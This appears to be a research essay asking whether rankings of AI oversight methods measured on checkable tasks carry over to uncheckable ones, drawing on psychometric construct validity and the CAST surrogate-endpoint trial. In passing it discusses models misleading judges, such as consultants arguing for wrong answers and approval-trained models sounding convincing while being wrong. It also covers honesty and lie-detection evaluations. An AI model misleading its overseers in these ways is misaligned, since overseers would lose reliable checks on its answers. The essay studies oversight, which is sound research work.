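In a companion post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed a test. A language model trained on English and French text learns a lot about French, including tone, because it needs this to predict the next word. The experimenter trains it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of words, then asks about tone. Bilingual speakers grade the answers, but only at the end. Because the model has clearly learned something about tone, the design separates what it knows from whether it reports it.

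Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough to get good answers in the third. He thought success was much more likely if the experimenter also penalised implausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still see that "the word means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. With enough such checks, the model has to either answer truthfully or mislead very convincingly, and answering truthfully might be easier because it has learned to do so elsewhere. Even so, he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%.

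Jonathan Uesato, commenting on the post, was more pessimistic and gave a rough estimate of more than 80% for a negative result. He expected the model to do far better than chance on the third category and impress many people, while still giving some plausible but wrong answers. He thought plausibility training would make those answers harder to spot without eliminating them. The two men agreed that the experiment was worth running but differed partly over what should count as success. Uesato wanted performance to match direct supervision, which is a demanding standard if the aim is just to choose between methods.

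Uesato also thought that a negative result would count against relying on generalization, but not against having AI systems help people evaluate answers directly. So Christiano's doubts apply most to methods that train a model on one kind of question and trust it on another, and much less to debate or AI-written critiques.

Christiano wanted experiments with three to five categories instead of a thousand because he thinks the real situation has only a few: questions people can answer quickly, questions they can answer with careful thought, questions where careful people err but a very thorough analysis finds the mistake, and questions people never get right. For the selection argument, the sample size is therefore the number of jumps between categories that a benchmark covers. A benchmark of 100,000 questions from the first two categories covers only one jump, and the jump that matters is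 from the third category to the fourth.

Christiano acknowledged weaknesses in his analogy. Honest answers to questions about French resemble text the model has already seen, so honesty is easier to learn there than on subjects no person understands. To avoid this problem, he suggested using a game-playing system that had never read anything about its game. He also conceded that the difference between grammar and tone may not resemble the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, but he hoped that enough experiments would show which differences matter.

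### What a test measures

Psychologists often want to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They have long called the underlying problem one of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is taken to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) lists it alongside three other ways of justifying a test. To establish predictive validity, an investigator compares test scores with a later outcome, called the criterion. Concurrent validity uses a criterion measured at about the same time as the test. For content validity, the investigator defines all the relevant material and samples it systematically, as a vocabulary test might draw words from a dictionary.

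Someone testing an oversight method for uncheckable tasks cannot establish predictive, concurrent or content validity. Predictive and concurrent validity require a criterion, and the true task has no gold labels to serve as one. Content validity requires scoring a systematic sample of the tasks, but the experimenter can score only the checkable ones. That leaves construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl introduced for cases where no criterion or body of material is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured.

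Establishing construct validity means treating the interpretation of a test as a hypothesis and looking for results that would distinguish it from rival interpretations. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations are as informative as the strong ones, since scores on an ambition test should have correlated with class and career aims.

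Suppose people judge answers more accurately with an AI assistant. The assistant may have helped them reason, or they may have deferred to a model that knew more than they did. A researcher could test this on questions the model gets wrong, where their accuracy should hold up somewhat if the assistant helped them reason and collapse if they deferred. A method that works by deference may well top the ranking on tasks where the model is usually right and do badly where it isn't.

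The psychologist Samuel Messick later described two ways a test can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it should measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores depend on something unrelated to what the test should measure. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these terms to computing in 2021, in work on algorithmic fairness, and researchers have since applied them to AI benchmarks.

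Selecting tasks because they can be checked leaves some kinds of work underrepresented. Short questions with single answers leave out the combining of evidence, open disputes between experts and errors that every reviewer shares. Experiments that directly study deception have the same problem. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared techniques for making models honest in a suite of settings where models state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty did best. The researchers had to know when a model was lying, so the comparison could only include lies they could identify.

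Influences unrelated to the quality of oversight can distort results just as badly. A strong model may have seen the test questions during training, in which case a method that lets it repeat what it remembers does well on those questions and badly on new ones. Similarly, in tests with inserted flaws, evaluators may learn to spot the tampering. Christiano's worry about French is another example, because a model's familiarity with human answers on the subject would inflate the score of any method that drew on it. There is little reason to think that all methods benefit equally from such influences.

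Repeating an experiment on checkable tasks doesn't settle whether its results hold on tasks nobody can check. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, because few researchers have tested it the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Without valid measures, he argues, even results that replicate tell us little. If five laboratories rank debate above consultancy on the same reading questions, they have good evidence about how the two methods do on those questions.

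### When a proxy ranked treatments backwards

Medicine has faced this problem. Finding out whether a drug prevents death or disability may take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate endpoint for stroke.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate is good enough. Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. The surrogate must carry information about the outcome, and it must also satisfy:

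P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The treatment's entire effect on the true outcome has to show up in the surrogate, so that once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. A correlation between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee this.

That same year, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed what can happen when the condition fails. Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors were prescribing them because they expected this to save lives. The trial first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it did to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with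 26 of 743 on the corresponding placebo. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

Both drugs reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate, more than the placebo did, but patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on the placebo. The trial organisers had selected the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed best. Extra beats did indicate danger, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats didn't capture, and probably triggered fatal rhythms themselves. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse.

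The same thing can happen with oversight methods even if proxy scores and true scores are almost perfectly correlated. The table below gives invented scores for two methods, A and B, each applied to three models. No real experimenter could fill in the last column.

| Model | Method | Score on checkable task | Score on uncheckable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A | 55 | 35 |
| Small | B | 50 | 40 |
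| Medium | A | 75 | 55 |
| Medium | B | 70 | 60 |
| Large | A | 95 | 75 |
| Large | B | 90 | 80 |

Across all six rows, the two scores have a correlation of 0.95, and within each method the correlation is perfect. But with every model, A beats B by 5 points on the checkable task and loses to B by 5 points on the uncheckable one. The correlation is high because larger models do better on both tasks, which has no bearing on which method to choose. A could differ from B by training models to sound convincing, which gains some points where judges can look things up and loses more where they can't.

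Choosing an oversight method requires evidence that changing the method moves performance on the proxy and the true task in the same direction. A tight linear relationship across thousands of image classifiers doesn't provide that evidence if most of the spread along the line comes from differences in model quality. Medical researchers test a surrogate endpoint by collecting many trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, then checking whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Much of the support for blood pressure as a surrogate comes from such comparisons, which cover several classes of drug.

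The RLHF experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues somewhat resembles CAST, because training raised the judges' approval but not correctness. But the analogy has limits. The drugs in CAST lost to a placebo, which doesn't tell us how often surrogates misrank two reasonable treatments. CAST is also famous partly because its result surprised people. And the trial organisers could count deaths, so they discovered the reversal and stopped those drugs.

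### Does the argument prove too much?

Defenders of proxies can reply that all science extrapolates. Doctors give drugs to patients who differ from those in the trials, and engineers build bridges longer than any they have tested. If an unknown difference between the tested cases and the new ones were enough to discredit a result, nobody could apply what they learned from an experiment to new cases.

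Any two tasks differ, so the selection argument depends on a stronger claim, that the differences between checkable and uncheckable tasks change how methods compare. So far, most of the support for that claim is reasoning about mechanisms, with little measurement. The argument also doesn't show which other ranking would be right. A developer who learns that proxy rankings are biased, without learning in which direction, should trust the leading method less but has no reason to prefer the one in second place. CAST could overturn a ranking because it supplied new evidence about deaths. The selection argument gives a direction only where it identifies a mechanism, such as optimisation for approval, that helps a method on the proxy and hurts it on the true task.

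The reply explains less well why extrapolation succeeds elsewhere. When doctors extrapolate, they usually know something about how a drug works, and they see what happens to their patients afterwards. Cronbach and Meehl's example of temperature is more encouraging because it begins with only human judgement, that some things feel hotter than others. People then noticed that a column of mercury expands when things feel hot, that different observers agree on its length, and that it makes other observations more regular, since samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Eventually physicists developed a theory of heat that explained all this, and thermometers replaced touch as the standard.

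An oversight method might outgrow its original criterion in the same way. A method that at first only agreed with human judges on easy questions could turn out to give consistent results between observers and to predict things that judges alone couldn't. But agreement between observers is weaker evidence here than it was with thermometers. Two people reading a mercury column don't share a reason to misread it, while two AI judges trained on similar data, or two reviewers with the same background, may well have the same blind spot. Oversight also has no counterpart to the theory of heat. It most needs an equivalent of the melting points, a fact that the method predicts correctly and that nobody used in building it.

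Bowkis and colleagues propose something close to this, using checkable tasks. They suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, and research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ended. Using the research problems is a direct attempt to avoid selection, because the answer was open and the judgements were fuzzy when the researchers did the work, and the gold label arrived afterwards. This only partly succeeds, because a project has to reach a clear result before anyone can use it as a test. The sample therefore leaves out research questions that are still in dispute and those on which a whole field has settled on the wrong answer without yet realising it.

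## The case for judging transfer by what each method assumes

On a third view, a ranking of oversight methods could carry over to some uncheckable tasks and not to others, depending on the conditions each method needs to work. Someone choosing a method for an uncheckable task should therefore ask what those conditions are and whether the task meets them before looking at the scores.

Burns and colleagues recommend a similar approach in an appendix on how to study the supervision of superhuman systems using today's models. They call an experiment analogous to the future problem if its results don't rely on assumptions that will later break down. They advise researchers to list their assumptions so that it is easier to see when a result might stop holding. They do this for one of their own comparisons, in which, with the largest models, putting a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt worked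 at least as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels. They suspect this result overstates how well prompting would work on future models, because prompting works best on questions like those the model saw in pretraining, and many test questions were probably like that. If a future model has abilities that no text ever displayed, prompting's performance might drop more than fine-tuning's. They hadn't tested this conjecture.

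A failed assumption can change the ranking only if some methods depend on it more than others, so the useful comparison is between the methods' lists of assumptions. If all methods depend equally on an assumption, its failure is part of the task effect in the earlier decomposition.

### Weak-to-strong training with a confidence term

In plain weak-to-strong training, a student with unlimited data would reproduce its supervisor's errors too, and PGR would be 0. The confidence term of Burns and colleagues also trains the student towards its own verdicts. The loss on one example is:

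loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and w is the supervisor's. The student's own verdict, h, is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when f equals the target:

CE(f, target) = −[target × log f + (1 − target) × log(1 − f)]

The training target is (1 − α) × w + α × h, where the weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of yes at 0.2 and the student puts it at 0.9, so w is 0.2 and h is 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training supports the student's answer over the supervisor's.

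This helps only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees. In a yes/no task, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If they disagree on a share d of the test questions and the student is right in a share r of those, then:

student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = d × (2r − 1)

The left-hand side is the numerator of PGR. If the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of questions and the student is right on 75% of those, the student beats its supervisor by 10 points. If the student is right on only 40% of them, it does 4 points worse. The confidence term encourages disagreement, so it raises d and relies on r being above one half.

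The results fit this account. The term did best with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, reaching a median PGR of nearly 80%, compared with about 25% for plain training. With smaller students, whose own opinions are presumably worse, it did slightly worse than plain training. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight gain with models from the GPT-2 family, though it also gave the term less weight (α = 0.2).

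The method also depends on how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes, and they dropped examples from any dataset in which one answer made up more than 55%. If one program in a hundred is malicious, that threshold would label half the programs malicious. They say that when the answers are unbalanced, the threshold should come from the weak supervisor's predictions. That is reasonable, but it works only if those predictions are roughly right about how common the problem is.

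### Contrast-consistent search

Unsupervised elicitation has no supervisor, so it relies on some property that true answers have and others lack. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues' *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researcher writes each yes/no question twice, once answered "Yes" (x+) and once answered "No" (x−), and records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each text. Subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and doing the same for the "No" versions, removes most of the difference that comes from the final word alone. A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns each activation into a probability p that the statement is true. Training the probe minimises this loss,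 averaged over all questions:

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers scored it both ways and kept the higher accuracy. That step requires labels, although they describe a way to do it without them in principle. They had also balanced the labels in every dataset.

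Their justification was that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of a question can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

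The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS implicitly assumes that this feature is knowledge once normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". Farquhar and colleagues broke this assumption in several experiments, including one that only added a random word to the end of each prompt.

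### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is the label-searching algorithm that Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced. It gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum over examples of log P(label | its question, all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

P is the pretrained model's probability, and α is a weight, usually 50 at first. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps a change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck on an early mistake, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

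Suppose the examples include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Labelling the first two true and their reverses false is logically consistent, and a model with an ordinary notion of harmlessness can predict each label from the others. Swapping every label is equally consistent, but the model assigns those labels a lower probability. The model's understanding of "harmless" therefore determines which labelling is chosen, a choice CCS leaves open.

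The same feature limits ICM, which assumes that the concept most coherent to the model is the one people meant. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a private taste in poems that a model had no way to predict, the method did no better than chance. They say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets a principle as intended, and suggest scalable oversight techniques for this. On an uncheckable task, ICM may therefore need another oversight method to confirm its assumption.

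### Easy-to-hard training

Burns and colleagues point out that easy-to-hard training differs from their main setup because its labels are correct and only the kind of question changes. It therefore needs the easy labels to single out the intended concept, but doesn't need the student model to depart from its supervisor's labels.

Reporting the truth and repeating popular opinion may fit the easy labels equally well, as with Christiano's intended and instrumental policies. The outcome then depends on which rule the model learns more readily, as it does in CCS. Unlike a user of CCS, the researcher can add evidence. A few dozen questions on which experts have overturned a popular belief would penalise repeating popular opinion. This works only if someone has thought of the rival rule and a question exists that separates it from reporting the truth. A rule that always matches expert opinion,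 even where experts are wrong, would fit the added questions too.

### Debate

According to Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, a debater has a reason to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. This assumes that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend in front of the particular judge. If a debater claims that a program handles every input, its opponent can win by naming one input that crashes it. But if the claim is that an honesty test will still work on next year's models, there may be no single fact that refutes it, and the judge may prefer the more fluent side.

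In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a different account based on coherence, which they define as the joint probability a model gives to all of its answers (the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on). They argue that debate maximises coherence and that ICM maximises a closely related quantity. Their main theorem is that coherence-maximising methods do well when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that generates the right answers. The proof assumes that the order of examples doesn't affect the model, which is only approximately true of language models, and their experiments are preliminary.

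If Qiu and colleagues are right, debate and ICM should fail together on tasks where the pretrained model's expectations are wrong, and their ranking relative to each other may stay the same. If debate instead depends on refutation, it can fail on its own when the model's expectations are sound but the judge can't follow the argument. We therefore need to know why a method works before we can list its assumptions, and for debate that is still unsettled.

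### The conditions side by side

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are unusually easy for unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. These datasets often contain no feature more prominent than truth, equal numbers of true and false examples, and only questions that the model can answer. A real task may have none of these properties. For instance, most examples in a search for malicious code are harmless, and a conceptual research question may have no answer that the model can find. On datasets without these properties, none of the techniques they tested did reliably well. They didn't test weak-to-strong methods, so the first row of the table is based on the work of Burns and colleagues.

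| Method | What it assumes | How a benchmark tends to satisfy it | How an uncheckable task might break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training with a confidence term | The student is usually right when it confidently disagrees | Questions resemble the pretraining text, and answers are balanced | The student confidently repeats a common misconception, or true cases are rare |
| Contrast-consistent search | Truth is the most prominent feature that satisfies the loss | Questions carry no opinions or other distracting patterns | The text shows what its author believes, and the probe finds that instead |
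| Internal coherence maximization | The model's most coherent reading of the task is the intended one | The concept is familiar, such as mathematical correctness | The concept is new, or people use the word in an unusual sense |
| Easy-to-hard training | Only the intended rule fits the easy labels | Easy and hard questions have the same kind of answer key | "What experts would say" also fits, and the experts are wrong on the hard cases |
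| Debate | Before this judge, a lie is easier to refute than to defend | A debater can point to a calculation or a passage | The dispute turns on a judgement the judge can't follow |

### The yardstick also shapes the order

Rankings can also change when only the measure changes. Most debate experiments score a method by how often the judge is right, and compare debate with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that such experiments don't extend to other protocols. When the consultant is assigned an answer at random, the comparison shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. If the consultant can choose its answer, the score depends heavily on how honest current models are.

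They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better an AI agent does with the judge by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the agent argue for it. p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the agent argue for that answer in a separate run, so the two needn't add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive value means the agent scores higher when it argues for the true answer.

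The table below gives invented figures for four protocols. In the last, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust, the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it.

| Protocol | Judge's average probability on the true answer | p(true) | p(false) | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Consultancy, answer assigned at random | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
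| Debate, both sides arguing at once | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| OpenTrust, with an agent that picks the right answer 90% of the time | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Believing everything ranks best on accuracy but worst on ASD, because it rewards a lie as much as the truth. The 90% figure is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems when it was free to choose.

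Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried ASD on 100 such problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some of which had a calculator. They reported a version based on squared errors, which equals 2 × (p(true) − p(false)) and so can't exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, a single one-sided argument 1.23 and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Consultancy did much worse than the judge alone, perhaps because a consultant that can answer the judge's questions has more chances to mislead it. Debate's lead over the judge alone is small for a sample of 100. The four protocols ranked in the same order on a second score, based on the accuracy of the judge's final probabilities and how often the agent would choose to lie, so the choice of measure mattered less here than in the invented table.

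ASD suits a developer who will train a model on the judge's verdicts, because it measures what that training would reward. For a developer who only wants correct answers from a model known to be honest, accuracy is the better measure. Neither measure suits weak-to-strong training or unsupervised elicitation, where no agent argues before a judge, so no single ranking yet covers all the methods. ASD is also limited because someone has to know which answer is true, researchers instruct the lying agent to argue for the wrong answer, and an average can hide a rare lie that succeeds completely. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that protocols that do well in their tests may do so only in domains where the truth is available.

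### Checking the conditions

If this view is right, breaking a condition should change the ranking only when the methods depend on it to different degrees. One experiment by Burns and colleagues supports this. They wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, which made its errors trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term and from about 0.2 to almost 0 without it. The method with the term still scored higher, but the difference was within the margin of error, and neither method was worth using.

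Predictions based on a method's assumptions can also be wrong. Canavan and colleagues had reason to expect CCS to fail when every solution in its training set was incorrect, because subtracting the averages should then also remove the information about truth. CCS did at least as well as it did on a balanced set, though it did much worse when every solution was correct. Reasoning from assumptions may also miss conditions that matter.

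It is harder to find out whether an uncheckable task meets the conditions. In the formula for weak-to-strong training, a researcher can measure d, the share of questions on which student and supervisor disagree, without labels. But measuring r, the share of those disagreements in which the student is right, requires the correct answers to the disputed questions, on which the supervisor may be wrong. With CCS, a researcher can check whether the probe's answers follow a feature such as a question's length or its author's politics, but only if someone has thought of that feature. Even the balance of a dataset is unknown if nobody can tell which examples are malicious.

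A developer could estimate r on checkable tasks and assume that it carries over. Whether it does is a narrower version of the original question and easier to reason about. The estimate needn't be precise, because beating the supervisor depends on r staying above one half. There may be a specific reason to expect r to fall, such as a misconception that is common in the pretraining text. If r was 0.95 on every checkable task tried, a moderate drop would do little harm, but if it was 0.55, even a small drop could take it below one half.

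The assumptions are therefore more useful for ruling a method out than for approving one. One known violation is enough to discount a method's place in the ranking, but finding none may only mean that nobody could see it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If an assumption fails there, the method still produces confident answers, and its users may not find out until the consequences are catastrophic.

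## Do methods keep their order from one checkable task to another?

Nobody can test directly whether a ranking of oversight methods carries over to uncheckable tasks, but researchers can test whether it carries over from one checkable task to another. If the order changes between checkable tasks, there is less reason to expect it to hold on uncheckable ones. A stable order would be evidence that the ranking does carry over, but weaker evidence, because checkable tasks may share features that uncheckable tasks lack.

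Four sets of experiments compared several methods on several kinds of task. None of the researchers calculated how well the rankings agreed, so readers have to work out the methods' order from the scores.

### A different fix for each setting

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training in three settings. In the first, models answered yes/no questions from 22 language datasets on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. In the second, they solved chess puzzles by writing the best move in a position. In the third, they acted as reward models, predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, with data from ChatGPT's training. The models, from the 2023 GPT-4 family, are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

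The results of plain training on weak labels varied widely across the three settings. On the language tasks, it recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. On chess, it could recover over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, it usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

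Burns and colleagues then tried three ways of improving on plain training. The confidence term rewards the student for being confident in its own judgments. In bootstrapping, the weak model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strongest student. Generative fine-tuning trains the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies before it sees any weak labels, without telling it which replies people preferred. A dash in the table means that the main results don't include that combination.

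| Setting | Confidence term | Bootstrapping | Generative fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap | Small gains in early trials | – |
| Chess puzzles | – | Clear gains, especially for larger students | – |
| Reward modelling | – | No gain | Raised PGR by about 10–20% |

Each setting had a different best method, and Burns and colleagues say that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings. The confidence term also can't be applied unchanged to a task where the model writes a chess move, because it needs an estimate of how common each answer is, which is only practical when there are few possible answers. A ranking of the three fixes on language tasks therefore can't be fully compared with one on chess.

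Bootstrapping is the only fix with a result in every row. Its results plausibly differ because widening the gap affected plain training differently across settings. On chess, plain training recovered a smaller share of the gap as the gap widened, so several short steps worked better than one long one. In the other two settings the share stayed roughly level or rose, so short steps had little to improve. A developer can't find out which pattern an uncheckable task follows, because that requires measuring PGR.

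The order was much steadier within the language setting. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and only eight of the 22 datasets, and the confidence term still beat plain training on most datasets when the student was much more capable than the supervisor. The exceptions were cases where the two were close in ability, and datasets on which larger models did worse even with gold labels.

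In some of their smaller comparisons, the order of two methods also changed with the size of the student or the accuracy of the weak labels, even within a single setting. Putting weakly labelled examples in the prompt did at least as well as plain fine-tuning with the largest students, but worse with small ones. Training only on the examples about which the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

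Even whether a student beats its supervisor can change from one task to another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) noted that people may have to supervise work that is unfamiliar as well as difficult. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then had it label corrupted photographs to train a stronger student. The student beat its supervisor when the photographs were uncorrupted, but it did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption tested, so PGR was negative for those 11.

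Jeon and colleagues propose a method that trains several weak supervisors and lets the student learn which to rely on. When they moved from image classification to training a chatbot on human preferences, they could compare their method with only three of the seven rival methods they had used on images. Of the other four, the confidence term and one more didn't fit the form of the outputs, and bootstrapping and another didn't fit the task. Rankings usually include only the methods that someone could run, so a method's rank on one task may not predict its rank on another if the method can't be run there.

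It is not fully clear why weak-to-strong training helps in some cases and not in others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers complementary knowledge as an explanation. A student that starts at 60% accuracy may reach 75% after learning from a supervisor that is only 70% accurate, if each can answer questions the other can't. If this is right, the benefit depends partly on the combination of supervisor, student and task, and a method that did well with one combination might do little with another.

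### Debate against consultancy, and against no help at all

Debate experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because the same judge can answer the same questions under each method. Most early evidence came from one dataset, QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results held elsewhere, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the experiment, acted as debater and consultant. The judges were four language models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

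Three of the nine datasets asked about an article that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The debaters could quote from the article, and a tool verified the quotations. Another five datasets had no article and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, so the judge was at a disadvantage only if it was less able than the debaters. The last dataset asked college-level questions about images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

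Debate beat consultancy on every type of task tested. Khan and colleagues had found the same order on QuALITY in 2024, and it held on maths, logic and image questions with different models. This would be good evidence of a stable ranking if debate and consultancy were the only two methods.

The comparison between debate and no help was less stable. The table shows how debate did against the same judge answering alone and, on tasks with an article, without having read it.

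| Judge | Questions about a hidden article | Questions with no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate and answering alone did not differ significantly on the image questions (p = 0.11), where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most relevant to oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters when there was no article. The two middle rows show a small benefit or none, and the one significant result is not strong evidence, given how many comparisons they made.

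The likely explanation is that debaters supplied missing facts when the judge couldn't see the article, but had to help it reason better when nothing was hidden, which they did much less reliably. Consistent with this, every judge did better when it could read the article than with debate. Supervisors of very capable systems will probably lack both facts and reasoning ability, so a ranking from reading-comprehension questions covers only part of their problem.

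Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than in the earlier work on QuALITY. On questions without an article, debater strength made little difference. Changing how the debates ran, such as holding one round instead of three or having debaters speak at the same time instead of in turn, made no significant difference.

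Even the stable result depends on the rule that the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also analysed a version, with the same tasks and models, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. It chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those about images. Under this rule, consultancy gave more accurate judgements than debate on the article questions. On the other types, the two were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and consultancy was more accurate with the weaker ones.

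Accuracy in this version depends on how often the AI is right. If c is the share of questions on which it argues for the right answer, then:

judge's accuracy = c × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − c) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Kenton and colleagues found that judges did slightly better in consultancy than in debate when the AI was right, and much worse when it was wrong. As an invented example of this pattern, suppose judges score 95% in consultancy when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong, against 88% and 50% in debate. If the AI is right on 88% of questions, consultancy scores 86.0% and debate 83.4%. If it is right on 71%, consultancy scores 73.3% and debate 77.0%. The order changes when the AI is right on about 81% of questions. On the image questions in the actual experiment, debate only matched consultancy, so the real crossing point was lower, but the mechanism is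 the same.

On an uncheckable task, nobody knows c. A developer who expects the AI to be right nearly always should prefer consultancy for accuracy, but debate is better for catching the AI's mistakes. The trade-off between the two methods on checkable tasks may carry over to uncheckable ones better than their ranking does.

### Methods for teaching a reward model to follow instructions

Clymer and colleagues come closest to testing many methods on many changes of task. They use 69 pairs of training and test data. Each method adjusts a reward model using only the training data, and the model then has to pick the better of two responses to an instruction. In "extreme" pairs, the test data looks very different from the training data. For example, the model learns from Python programming and then judges answers about American history. In "probing" pairs, the test data is designed to reveal a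 particular fault, such as preferring answers that repeat a human misconception.

Clymer and colleagues' largest model, LLaMA-30B, did very well on many extreme pairs with standard fine-tuning. After training on Python problems, for example, it judged 84% of the history questions correctly. But the probing pairs suggest that it hadn't learned to recognise whether a response follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues compared it with a crude baseline, an untrained model that always picks the response whose text it predicts more easily. The fine-tuned model matched the baseline's choice on 70% of the test examples and the correct answer on only 66%.

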